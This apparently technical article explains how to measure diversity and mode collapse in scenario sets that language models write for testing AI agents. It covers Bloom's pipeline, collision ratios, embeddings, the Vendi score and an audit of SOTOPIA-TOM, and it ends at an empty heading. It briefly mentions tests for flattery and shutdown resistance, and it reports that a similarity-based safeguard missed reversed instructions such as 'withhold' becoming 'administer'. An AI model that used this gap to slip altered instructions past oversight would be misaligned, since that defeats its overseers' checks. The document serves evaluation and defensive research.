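# Measuring diversity and mode collapse in scenario sets written by language models

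## Scenario sets written by language models, and how they come out narrow

A scenario set is a collection of test situations for AI agents. Each scenario names some agents, gives them roles and goals, describes the conditions they work under and adds a disturbance, such as a supplier who stops delivering. Developers run an AI system through the whole set and report how often it fails. Writing these sets by hand takes a long time, so developers now often have a language model write them. The generator of a set is the model together with its prompt and settings.

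A generator can write a hundred scenarios in an afternoon, but they may describe only a handful of different situations. The failure rate measured on the set then reflects only those situations. An auditor has to find out whether this has happened, how badly, and what to do about it.

### How Bloom builds a set

Bloom is an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic. It writes tests for one behaviour at a time, for instance flattery, or resistance to being shut down. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe how it works. A researcher starts with a configuration file, the "seed", which holds a description of the behaviour, example transcripts if there are any, and the choice of models. Four stages follow:

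1. Understanding: a model reads the description and the examples and writes a detailed account of what the test should measure.
2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the simulated user, the standing instructions for the model under test, the environment, and an example of how the behaviour might show itself.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and any software tools, and carries on the conversation with the model under test.
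4. Judgment: a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The team used this method to build tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models. The tests took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate.

The ideation stage determines how broad a scenario set is. Bloom has a diversity setting, which fixes the share of scenarios that start from a new idea. At a diversity of 0.2, a suite of 50 tests contains ten base scenarios, and the ideation model writes four slightly altered versions of each to make up the rest. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation, has two simpler settings: a number of base scenarios and a list of named variations to apply to each. Five base scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests. One of the stock variations,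 "noise", changes only a minor detail, such as the user's name or a tool's name. Such variants show whether a behaviour persists under small changes, but they add very little breadth, so the 15 tests are better counted as five situations.

Bloom also reports a diversity figure for the finished suite, which is a model's rating rather than a statistic computed from the texts. This model, called the meta-judge, receives the judge's scores and summaries for the whole suite and rates the suite's diversity from 1 to 10. (The diagram in Anthropic's shorter announcement shows a scale of 0 to 10.) Gupta and colleagues checked the rating by generating six suites of 50 conversations, each with a different diversity setting, which they hid from the meta-judge. The ratings followed the settings closely, and the less diverse suites got the same rating in all three repetitions.

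That is decent evidence that the meta-judge can spot forty reworkings among fifty tests. The experiment does not test the harder case, in which fifty supposedly separate ideas come out alike. The diversity setting does not help with that case either, because it counts a scenario as distinct whenever the ideation model wrote it as a new one.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature flattens these probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. Because of the random draw, the same prompt produces a different text each time, but the scenarios in those texts can still be alike.

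Language models often write scenarios that differ in wording but repeat the same characters and settings. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again? (2026)* takes its title from one example, an old lighthouse keeper named Elias who keeps appearing in stories by language models.

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers. A model that always gives 4 as the sum of 2 and 2 has not collapsed, because no other answer is acceptable. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) refer to a small set of "familiar semantic modes", where a mode is roughly a cluster of answers with the same content. The term "mode collapse" comes from older image generators. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse was rare in those systems and partial collapse was common. One of its examples is a generator that makes many pictures of the same dog from different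 angles. Narrow scenario sets usually show a similar partial collapse, in which the scenarios differ in detail but repeat the same basic situation.

Researchers mostly suspect that post-training, the later part of a model's training, makes scenario sets narrow. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, optimization towards people's preferences, and reinforcement learning. Nearly every generator in practical use has gone through post-training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) are among those who find that it narrows what a model writes, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*.

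To call outputs too concentrated, one needs something to compare them with. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make the comparison explicit. They take the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, once for the model and once for the population the model should represent, and divide the first by the second:

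R = (collision probability of the model) / (collision probability of the target)

A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates the opposite fault, over-dispersion. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models in the study had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before any further fine-tuning. On programming problems, the same four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. An auditor therefore can't assume that a generator is too narrow for a given task.

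Two long texts almost never coincide word for word, so for scenarios "coincide" has to give way to "resemble". The usual tool is an embedding, a vector that represents a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Cosine similarity measures the closeness of two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Xu and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 100 prompts and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of stories from the same prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the average was about 0.70, and it rose to about 0.81 when the model had to continue the opening of a book. Some of that similarity must come from the shared opening. Likewise, a hundred scenarios about one market will resemble each other somewhat, however well the model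 varies them.

Reading scenarios one at a time does not reveal a lack of variety across the set. *Evaluation Blindness (2026)* makes this point about reinforcement learning, where the reward keeps improving and each output scores well while the outputs as a group lose variety. No score for a single output can register this loss. A model acting as judge can detect part of it, but only if prompted to assess diversity. Likewise, a reviewer who approves scenarios one by one may have good reason to approve each one and still approve the same situation seventy times.

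Mode collapse is easy to confuse with model collapse, a different problem. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degeneration over generations of models, each of which learns from data that the previous one produced. Rare events disappear first. Suppose a kind of event has a probability of 1% and the next model learns from 100 samples. The chance that none of the samples contains such an event is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and a model that learns only from those samples cannot recover it. In the late stage, the models converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variation.

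Researchers disagree about how much of a threat this is. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each round of training, performance fell only slightly. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs? (2025)* cites several studies in which adding generated data to the original data, rather than replacing the original, kept the error bounded. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. One is the disappearance or blurring of modes in the real data. Some authors call this "mode collapse", which explains much of the confusion.

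A scenario generator can show mode collapse even if it was never trained on its own output. Model collapse becomes a concern only if a developer trains the next generator on scenarios from the last one.

### A market with five kinds of trouble

In an invented example, a developer wants to test an AI agent that trades for clients in a simulated market with other trading agents. A generator writes 100 scenarios. Someone sorts them by type of disturbance and finds five types. The developer runs each scenario once and counts a failure whenever the agent breaks a market rule or loses its client's money through an avoidable mistake.

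| Disturbance | Scenarios | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good runs short | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| A seller misdescribes the goods | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| A buyer does not pay | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Sellers secretly agree on a price | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| The system that records trades breaks down | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent fails in 10 of the 100 scenarios, so the developer reports a failure rate of 10%. But the average of the five rates in the last column is 42%. The two figures differ because the first weights each scenario equally and the second weights each kind equally, and the generator happened to write most often about the one disturbance that the agent handles perfectly.

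Neither figure is the rate at which the agent would fail in deployment. That rate depends on how often each kind of trouble arises in the real market:

deployment failure rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅

Here r is the agent's true failure rate on a kind and w is that kind's share of real cases. If the real shares were 40, 30, 20, 8 and 2%, and the rates in the table were exact, the sum would be 20%. The 10% figure uses the generator's shares in place of the real ones, and the 42% figure treats a breakdown of the recording system as being as common as a shortage. There is no reason to believe either assumption. Even with the right shares, the formula would hold only if the five kinds covered everything that happens in the real market, the scenarios of each kind were typical of it, and the agent behaved in the simulation as it does outside. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a similar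 limit for Bloom. They generally do not know how prevalent a behaviour really is in a model, so they have no true rate to check the elicitation rate against.

The 42% also depends heavily on the last row, which contributes 20 of the 42 percentage points but contains only one scenario. If the agent had passed that test, the average would have dropped to 22%, while the overall rate would have moved only from 10% to 9%. One failure in one trial is compatible with almost any true rate, because the standard exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. For two failures in four trials, it still runs from about 7% to 93%.

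Running the single scenario again reduces the effect of chance in any one run, which can be considerable. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, those with middling average scores varied most between runs, because small differences in the conversation could change the outcome. But repeated runs of one breakdown cannot show how the agent copes when the system fails at a different moment, or loses some trades and keeps others. For that the developer needs more scenarios of the same kind.

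Whether this generator has collapsed depends on the mix of scenarios the developer wanted. Two scenarios drawn at random from the set (with replacement) have a 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.04² + 0.01², or about 52%, chance of being the same kind. If the developer wanted the five kinds in equal numbers, the target is 20% and the ratio of Skobelev and colleagues is 2.6, which indicates a clear collapse. If seven in ten disturbances in the real market are shortages, and the other kinds match too, the ratio is 1 and the generator has faithfully reproduced the market's mix of disturbances. Even then, the set would be a poor test of what the agent does when the recording system breaks down.

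### Spread, repetition and gaps

An auditor of the market set has to find out three things. People tend to call all three "diversity", but each needs a different measurement.

The spread of a set depends on the distances between all its members. It can be measured by average cosine similarity or by the Vendi score, which expresses spread as an effective number of wholly different items. Seventy scenarios about shortages reduce the measured spread, but an auditor cannot tell from the figure alone which scenarios are responsible, or whether their resemblance matters for the test.

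The table does not show how much of the set repeats. The seventy shortages might be seventy different problems, with different goods, causes and temptations for the agent, or they might be three problems with the names changed. The agent passed all seventy. If they are independent tests, the 95% interval for its failure rate on shortages reaches up to about 5%, but if they are really three tests and the name changes make no difference to the outcome, it reaches up to about 71%. To find out how much repeats, an auditor has to compare individual scenarios and decide which are near-duplicates, meaning that they test the same thing however they are worded.

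A scenario set can be widely spread and free of repetition and still lack an important kind of scenario. Suppose the real market has a regulator who sometimes halts trading mid-session, and none of the 100 scenarios contains a halt. Deleting near-duplicates will not add one. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap when they had Bloom write political questions to test models for bias. They sorted the questions into requests for an opinion, questions about policy and cultural questions. The balance between opinion and policy shifted with the choice of ideation model. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 strongly favoured opinion, and GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 strongly favoured policy. None of the configurations they tried produced a significant number of cultural questions. They could see this gap because they had listed "cultural" as a category before counting.

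## Deciding when two scenarios count as different

Nobody can count the repeats among the seventy shortages without first deciding what makes two scenarios the same. Scenarios can differ at three levels: in their wording, in the situation they describe, and in what happens when the simulation runs. Suppose one of the shortages reads like this:

> A seller owes the client 100 sacks of grain. A flood has ruined most of the stock, and only 40 sacks will arrive. The client needs all 100 before trading closes. An unlicensed seller offers the missing 60. Market rules permit purchases from unlicensed sellers during a shortage.

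In another scenario, Marta promised the client a hundred sacks, but then water got into her barn and she can deliver only forty. A man without a licence has sixty to spare, and the agent may deal with him in a shortage. The two scenarios share almost no phrases, but the agent faces the same choice with the same consequences, so they differ only in wording.

A third scenario copies the first but changes "permit" to "forbid". Buying the sixty sacks was sensible in the first scenario, but in the third it breaks a market rule, which the developer counts as a failure. A reader skimming the set would probably mistake the third scenario for the repeat and Marta's for the new one.

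Scenarios with different descriptions can become identical in the simulation. Replacing the flood with a strike at the port changes the described situation. But if the simulator represents every shortage as a cut in deliveries and doesn't give the trading agent the cause, the two scenarios are the same test.

### The purpose of the test

Whether the cause of a shortage should count as a difference depends on what the developer wants to find out. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue this about language model output in general. They sort requests into eight categories, each with its own notion of a meaningful difference. Answers to a maths problem should agree on the result but may use different methods. Stories should differ in things like plot, setting and genre, not just vocabulary. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness,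 Heaven, Sin*, likewise holds that variation is neither good nor bad until someone states the task's objective.

None of the eight categories covers test scenarios, so an auditor has to write a definition. A workable one for the market is that two scenarios differ if an agent could handle one correctly and still fail the other, for a reason the test is about. If the test is about obeying market rules, "permit" and "forbid" make two scenarios, while the flood and the strike make one. If the test is about buying at the right time, and the agent can read the cause, the flood and the strike also count as different, because a strike may end tomorrow while the flooded grain can't be replaced until the next harvest.

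Jain and colleagues checked their scheme against human judgement by having two groups of 11 people mark 105 pairs of answers as "same" or "different". One group received the definition for the relevant category, and the other was asked only whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so people seem to apply much of the task-dependent definition without being told it.

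Three language models that had the category's definition in their prompt matched the unguided group's verdicts more closely than automatic measures without it. The models' rank correlations with those verdicts were 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a measure of vocabulary. These results support having a model judge scenario pairs directly, but the advantage is much less clear for creative writing, the category closest to scenario writing. There the three models scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, against 0.79 for embeddings, and the human labellers also agreed with each other least. However, 15 pairs per category are too few to show which method is better for scenarios. Having a model judge every pair also becomes expensive as sets grow, since a set of 100 scenarios contains 4,950 pairs and a set of 1,000 contains 499,500.

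### Four ways to represent a scenario

Most methods therefore turn each scenario into something a program can compare quickly. The simplest method is to embed the whole text. This takes almost no work, but names, scenery and the description of the market all affect the vector.

An auditor can instead embed only selected fields, such as the disturbance and the agent's goal. This removes much of the decorative detail, provided the generator writes its scenarios in fields or someone can reliably split them into fields. It fails if the auditor drops the field containing the decisive fact. In the grain example, the word "forbid" might well appear under "market rules" rather than "disturbance".

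Extracting structured attributes goes further. A language model fills in a form for each scenario that records which good is short, how much is missing, and whether the agent may buy from unlicensed sellers. A program then compares the forms entry by entry. Marta's story and the original should yield identical forms, and the "forbid" version should differ in exactly one entry. However, the model can fill in entries incorrectly, and scenarios that differ only in facts the form leaves out will count as the same.

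The fourth option is a fingerprint of the executed run, such as a list of who traded what, with whom, in which round and at roughly what price. It is the only one of the four that can show that the flood and the strike produce the same events. However, the fingerprint also depends on the agent under test. An agent that never deals with unlicensed sellers will act identically under "permit" and "forbid", so the two fingerprints will match even though the scenarios would distinguish a rule-breaking agent from a careful one. The same scenario can also produce different fingerprints by chance, so an auditor needs to run each scenario several times.

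### Fingerprints in driving tests

One example of a fingerprint comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) had a language model write scenarios in which two other vehicles try to cause a collision with the car under test. A stronger model gave advice when progress stalled. Each scenario is a short program that gives each vehicle a target position and speed for each of six ten-second steps. Positions come from a grid of eight cells around the car under test.

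The fingerprint F of a scenario is the set of its twelve commands, with speeds rounded down to bands of 10 mph so that a trivial change of speed does not count. It describes the program, so it sits between the written situation and the recorded drive. The distance between two scenarios is the Jaccard distance, the share of all commands in either fingerprint that the two do not have in common:

d(A, B) = 1 − |F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A) ∪ F(B)|

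Two scenarios that differ in a single command share 11 out of 13 distinct commands, so their distance is about 0.15.

Ghazal and colleagues also counted the distinct fingerprints among the scenarios that ended in a collision and divided by the number of scenarios run. This "unique-failure ratio" averaged 0.900 for Teach-to-Crash over two experimental setups. It was 0.636 for ChatScene, which uses a language model to turn descriptions into driving scripts, and 0.519 for PAFOT, a genetic search without a language model. They say that ChatScene's varied language often produced similar behaviour.

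That can certainly happen, but the ratio is weak evidence for it. Dividing by all scenarios mixes two things, how often a method causes a crash and how often its crashes repeat. The published rates for the first setup allow a rough separation, in averages per run:

| Method | Scenarios run | Collisions | Distinct fingerprints among collisions | Share of scenarios | Share of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
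| Teach-to-Crash | 449 | 409 | 405 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ChatScene | 384 | 201 | 199 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| PAFOT | 472 | 366 | 236 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

ChatScene's ratio is low because only about half of its scenarios ended in a collision, though nearly every collision had a unique fingerprint. PAFOT, by contrast, kept finding the same failures. Even the 0.99 overstates the variety, since changing one command out of twelve is enough for a failure to count as new. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no dedicated ablation for diversity, so the variety can't be credited to the stronger model's advice.

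### What sentence embeddings miss

Recording a run takes a working simulator and a lot of computing time, so many audits will start with text embeddings. These are weakest at detecting changes that reverse the meaning, such as replacing "permit" with "forbid". Embedding models learn word meanings from the surrounding words, and opposites tend to appear in the same contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason a sentence and its negation have embeddings that are close together.

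Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, measured how often embedding models miss a change in meaning. They converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, made one controlled change in each graph, and turned the result back into text, so that "The snake bites the tiger" became "The tiger bites the snake", for example. They then tested whether each of 29 embedding models placed the original closer to a true paraphrase than to the altered sentence. The altered sentence scored at least as close as the paraphrase in 31% of cases when a word had been replaced by its opposite, in 29% when the change was a negation, and in 21% when two participants had swapped roles. The model ranked highest of the 29 on a public leaderboard came 20th in this test, so leaderboard position is a poor guide to which models avoid the error.

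Embeddings also capture differences in quantity poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differ only in the number. An embedding model passed if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Thirteen models averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. This evidence is indirect, since the task matches questions to answers rather than comparing two scenarios, but it suggests that embeddings can't be relied on to separate a shortfall of 60 sacks from one of 6.

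*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a small single-author study, is the most direct test of similarity as a check on meaning. Among other things, it tested a safeguard in a working agent system that should raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same thing. The safeguard missed all 56 harmful rewrites. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" still gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. The safeguard did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, and both changes are easy to imagine in a market scenario.

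These experiments used single sentences or short instructions. In a scenario of several paragraphs, one changed word probably moves the embedding even less.

Embeddings can detect such changes, though. Frias points out that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing nearly all the words. In a collection of natural examples, the reversals therefore share far more words with the original than the restatements do, and embedding similarity mostly reflects that overlap. With word overlap held equal, the two best of nine embedding configurations ranked a restatement closer to the original than a reversal 79 to 90% of the time. The configuration used in the safeguard did no better than chance.

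### Choosing a representation with labelled pairs

The choice of representation thus depends on the set and on the definition of a difference, and an auditor can test it on a sample of pairs. Drawing the pairs at random wastes effort, because most random pairs are obviously different. Frias's result suggests filling four groups of equal size:

| | Nearly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
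| Same test | Only the seller's name changes | The flood and Marta's barn |
| Different test | "Permit" becomes "forbid" | A shortage and an unpaid bill |

If the set doesn't contain enough pairs of every kind, the auditor can write more by hand, by changing one fact in an existing scenario or retelling it in new words.

At least two people then label every pair as "same" or "different", independently, with the written definition in front of them and the similarity scores hidden. Raw agreement can flatter them. Suppose two labellers each mark 10 of 100 pairs as "same" but coincide on only five of those. They agree on 90 pairs, mostly because both say "different" nearly all the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

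α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Here the observed disagreement is 0.10, the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.18, and α is about 0.45. If each labeller had marked 50 pairs as "same", with the same 90% agreement, α would be about 0.80. Jain and colleagues report 90% agreement and an α of 0.67. When α is low, the usual cause is the definition. The labellers should review the pairs they disagreed on, make the definition more precise, and label a fresh sample.

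Next, the auditor uses each candidate representation to score every pair for similarity. The auditor can then compare the representations by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "same" pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "different" pair. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. Because AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, the auditor can choose a representation first and a threshold for near-duplicates afterwards.

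The auditor should calculate the AUROC separately for pairs with high and low word overlap. When Frias compared only reversals in nearly the same words with restatements in different words, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task. The same configurations ranged from 0.44 to 0.815 when all four groups counted equally. An auditor who tested only those reversals and restatements would have rejected some usable embeddings. Conversely, comparing only name changes with unrelated scenarios would make almost any embedding look excellent.

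Frias had only ten pairs in each group, so the 95% interval around the best result, 0.90, was wide, from 0.73 to 1.00. With fifty "same" and fifty "different" pairs per comparison, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.84 to 0.96.

The last check uses pairs of scenarios from a different writer or generator. Frias tried to repair the safeguard with a formula combining cosine similarity and word overlap. The formula scored 0.75 on the project's own test texts but 0.53, close to chance, on texts from a separate writing session. An auditor who switches generators or substantially rewrites the prompt should label a new batch of pairs before trusting the old choice.

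## Scoring the spread of a set: pairwise distance and the Vendi score

Once an auditor has chosen a representation, they can compute the similarity of every pair of scenarios, but they need to summarize thousands of these similarities in one or two numbers. The usual summary is the average. The Vendi score uses the same similarities but also depends on which scenarios are similar to which, so two sets with the same average can have very different scores.

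### Mean pairwise distance

The mean pairwise cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs. For n texts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, defines it as

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Pairwise distance is easy to compute and explain. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the most commonly used embedding-based measure of diversity. The paper also reports that researchers use one name for different formulas and several names for the same formula, so an audit should always state the formula.

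In the market example, we can give two scenarios a similarity of 1 if they have the same kind of disturbance and 0 otherwise. Real embeddings don't give similarities of exactly 0 or 1, but using these values makes the arithmetic exact. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,571 match, so the mean similarity is 0.52 and the mean distance is 0.48.

Friedman and Dieng (2023) point out in *The Vendi Score* that the mean pairwise distance becomes less sensitive as a set grows more diverse. If a large set divides evenly among m wholly different kinds, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from 2 kinds to 4 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 16 to 32 raises it only from 0.94 to 0.97.

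They also show that the average does not reflect correlations between features. Suppose each scenario is about either grain or oil, and either a shortage or a fraud. Two scenarios have similarity 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they match on one, and 0 otherwise. One generator writes 25 scenarios for each of the four combinations. Another writes 50 grain shortages and 50 oil frauds. Both sets have a mean similarity of 0.495, although the second contains only half the combinations. The Vendi score is 2.83 for the first set and 2 for the second.

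### The Vendi score, step by step

Ecologists describe the diversity of a habitat by its effective number of species. A forest with ten species, one of which makes up nearly all the trees, has an effective number close to 1. Friedman and Dieng carried this idea over to collections that nobody has sorted into species. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the similarities in a table K with n rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j is the similarity of scenarios i and j, so the diagonal consists of ones.
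2. Divide every entry by n and compute the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they behave like shares of a whole.
3. Take the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0

Roughly, each eigenvalue measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction of variation. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that when similarity is 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds, as in the market example, each kind has one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to its share of the set. The eigenvalues are therefore 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Their entropy is 0.939, and the score is 2.56. By this measure, the 100 scenarios are about as diverse as two and a half completely different ones.

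The Vendi score runs from 1, when all scenarios are identical, to n, the number of scenarios, when no two have anything in common. Doubling the number of equally common kinds of scenario doubles the score, so an auditor can compare scores as ratios. Duplicating every scenario leaves the score unchanged because the proportions stay the same. If two sets of equal size each score 4 and have nothing in common, the combined set scores 8.

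The similarity function has to be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that no eigenvalue is negative. Cosine similarity satisfies this condition, but a language model's verdicts on individual pairs may not. Suppose a judge model marks A and B as the same, B and C as the same, and A and C as different. The table of ones and zeros for these three scenarios has a negative eigenvalue, so the Vendi score can't be computed, because it uses the logarithm of each eigenvalue's share. An auditor using such verdicts first has to make them consistent, for instance by sorting the scenarios into groups.

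Finding the eigenvalues of an n × n table takes time proportional to n³. If the similarities come from embeddings of d numbers each, a d × d matrix gives the same nonzero eigenvalues in time proportional to d²n, which is faster only when there are more scenarios than dimensions. A laptop can easily do either calculation for a few hundred scenarios. Computing time becomes a concern with tens of thousands of texts, where researchers use approximations such as the Nyström method, which works from a sample of the table's columns.

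### How much weight rare kinds receive

The ordinary Vendi score belongs to a family. Pasarkar and Dieng add a setting q, the order, which controls the weight of rare and common kinds:

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The sum includes only nonzero eigenvalues. The ordinary score is the limit as q approaches 1, and the score never rises as q increases. When q is 0, every kind counts the same, however rare. When q is infinite, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

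In the table below, the last column gives the scores after someone replaces the only recording-system breakdown with a 71st shortage.

| Order q | Market set | Market set without the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.39 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Infinite | 1.43 | 1.41 |

Losing an entire kind of disturbance changes the ordinary score by about 5%, so an auditor who checks only that score could easily mistake the loss for noise.

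The order-2 score here is 1 divided by the chance that two scenarios drawn at random, with replacement, are of the same kind. For this set, that chance was 52% and the score was 1.91. An even mix would score 5. The collapse ratio of Skobelev and colleagues divides the even mix's score by the set's score, which gives 2.6.

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates, but their evidence comes from image generators. Low orders are likely to mislead with text embeddings, because order 0 counts all nonzero eigenvalues, and a hundred texts that differ even slightly in wording will normally have a hundred of them. Orders of 0.1 to 0.5 have a milder form of the same problem. Orders 1 and 2 are a reasonable pair to report, and a count by category is a better way to look for rare kinds.

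### The audit of SOTOPIA-TOM

A published audit of a multi-agent scenario set shows what we can conclude from an average. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents in a workplace pass information to the right colleagues and keep secrets from the others. GPT-5.2 wrote the 160 scenarios, 20 for each of eight sectors such as healthcare and finance. It corrected logical errors in a second pass, and people then reviewed every scenario.

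To check the set's variety, the team embedded each scenario's sector label, shared goal, agent roles and main objectives with the model all-mpnet-base-v2. Cosine similarity averaged 0.42 across all 12,720 pairs of scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.13. It averaged 0.66 within sectors and 0.39 between them. The team concluded that the set has little redundancy, that the sectors differ in substance, and that scenarios within a sector are not paraphrases of one another.

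The evidence for these conclusions is fairly weak. Part of the gap between 0.66 and 0.39 arises because the embedded text includes the sector label. The embedded text also omits the facts each agent holds and the rules on sharing them, which largely determine what the agents have to do. An average also cannot rule out paraphrases. If a sector consisted of ten scenarios, each written twice, ten of its 190 pairs would have a similarity of about 1, but the sector would still average 0.66 if the other 180 averaged 0.64.

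A mean similarity of 0.42 also doesn't determine the spread of the whole set. Two invented sets of 160 scenarios, neither from SOTOPIA-TOM's data, both have this mean. In the first, every pair has a similarity of exactly 0.42. The second consists of three blocks of 93, 35 and 32 identical scenarios, with similarity 0 between blocks.

| Invented set | Mean similarity | Vendi score, order 1 | Vendi score, order 2 |
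|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally similar | 0.42 | 36.7 | 5.5 |
| Three blocks of copies | 0.42 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

A developer with the second set has three tests, and the average gives no hint of it.

The standard deviation would be 0 in the first invented set and about 0.49 in the second, so neither matches the reported 0.13. The mean and standard deviation together determine the order-2 score, which equals 1 divided by the average squared entry of K. For SOTOPIA-TOM, this score is about 5. The order-1 score depends on the full pattern of similarities, so computing it requires the embeddings.

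With real embeddings, a Vendi score is mainly useful for comparison with other sets scored in the same way. SOTOPIA-TOM's score of about five doesn't show that it contains only five situations. Its scenarios from different sectors still have an average similarity of 0.39 under this embedding, perhaps because they are all about colleagues exchanging information, and this shared background lowers the score. The 36.7 in the table isn't a literal count either. It comes from one large eigenvalue and 159 tiny ones, and in a real set, tiny eigenvalues may reflect only wording.

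### What else moves the score

The scale of the scores depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model. Rankings can change less than scores when the embedding model changes. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed its Vendi scores for one generator with five embedding models, and its main conclusions about which methods gave more varied ideas held. But agreement among embedding models is weak evidence if all of them place "permit" next to "forbid", because all the scores would then understate the same difference.

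The similarity function, or kernel, matters just as much. A common alternative to cosine similarity is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

The bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the first invented set, the embeddings have length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.42. The cosine kernel gives this set a score of 37. A Gaussian kernel gives it 18 with σ = 1, 94 with σ = 0.6, and 160, the maximum, with σ = 0.3. Someone who chooses the bandwidth after seeing the results can therefore get almost any score.

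Text length can distort the comparison too. Longer scenarios often repeat more standard material, such as the rules of the market, which raises their similarity. Many embedding models also cut off a text after a fixed number of tokens, so a disturbance in the last paragraph may not affect the vector. If the generator writes out its reasoning before the scenario, the auditor should remove the reasoning before embedding the text, as *Forty Shades of Blue* does before scoring answers.

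Sample size has a large effect at order 1 and a small one at order 2. If all pairs have a similarity of 0.42, the scores depend on the number of scenarios as follows:

| Scenarios | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 | 5.4 |
| 160 | 37 | 5.5 |
| 320 | 55 | 5.6 |

*Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) examines how many samples the score needs to converge. With cosine similarity, that number is roughly proportional to the embedding's dimension. For photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had nearly converged at 5,000 samples. With a Gaussian kernel, the order-1 score was still rising at 20,000 samples, both for photographs and for paragraphs about countries written by GPT-4.

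The proposed remedy is a truncated Vendi score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the sum of the rest equally among them so that they add up to 1. This score stabilizes once the sample size n is on the order of t, whatever the kernel. The order-2 Vendi score needs no truncation because its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for every kernel.

None of these guarantees is much use for a set of 160 scenarios. At order 2, the proven 95% bound on the error in 1/√VS is 0.86 at that size, and 1/√VS itself lies between 0 and 1. The actual error is probably far smaller, but an auditor has to estimate it by resampling. Sampling error arises only when the auditor uses the set to draw conclusions about the generator, because the score is exact for the set itself.

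Incoherent text can also raise the Vendi score, which increases with any kind of dissimilarity. For example, a generator that strings trade terms together at random may produce scenarios with little in common. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. For scenarios, that means checking validity first and scoring only the valid ones.

### A protocol for comparing sets

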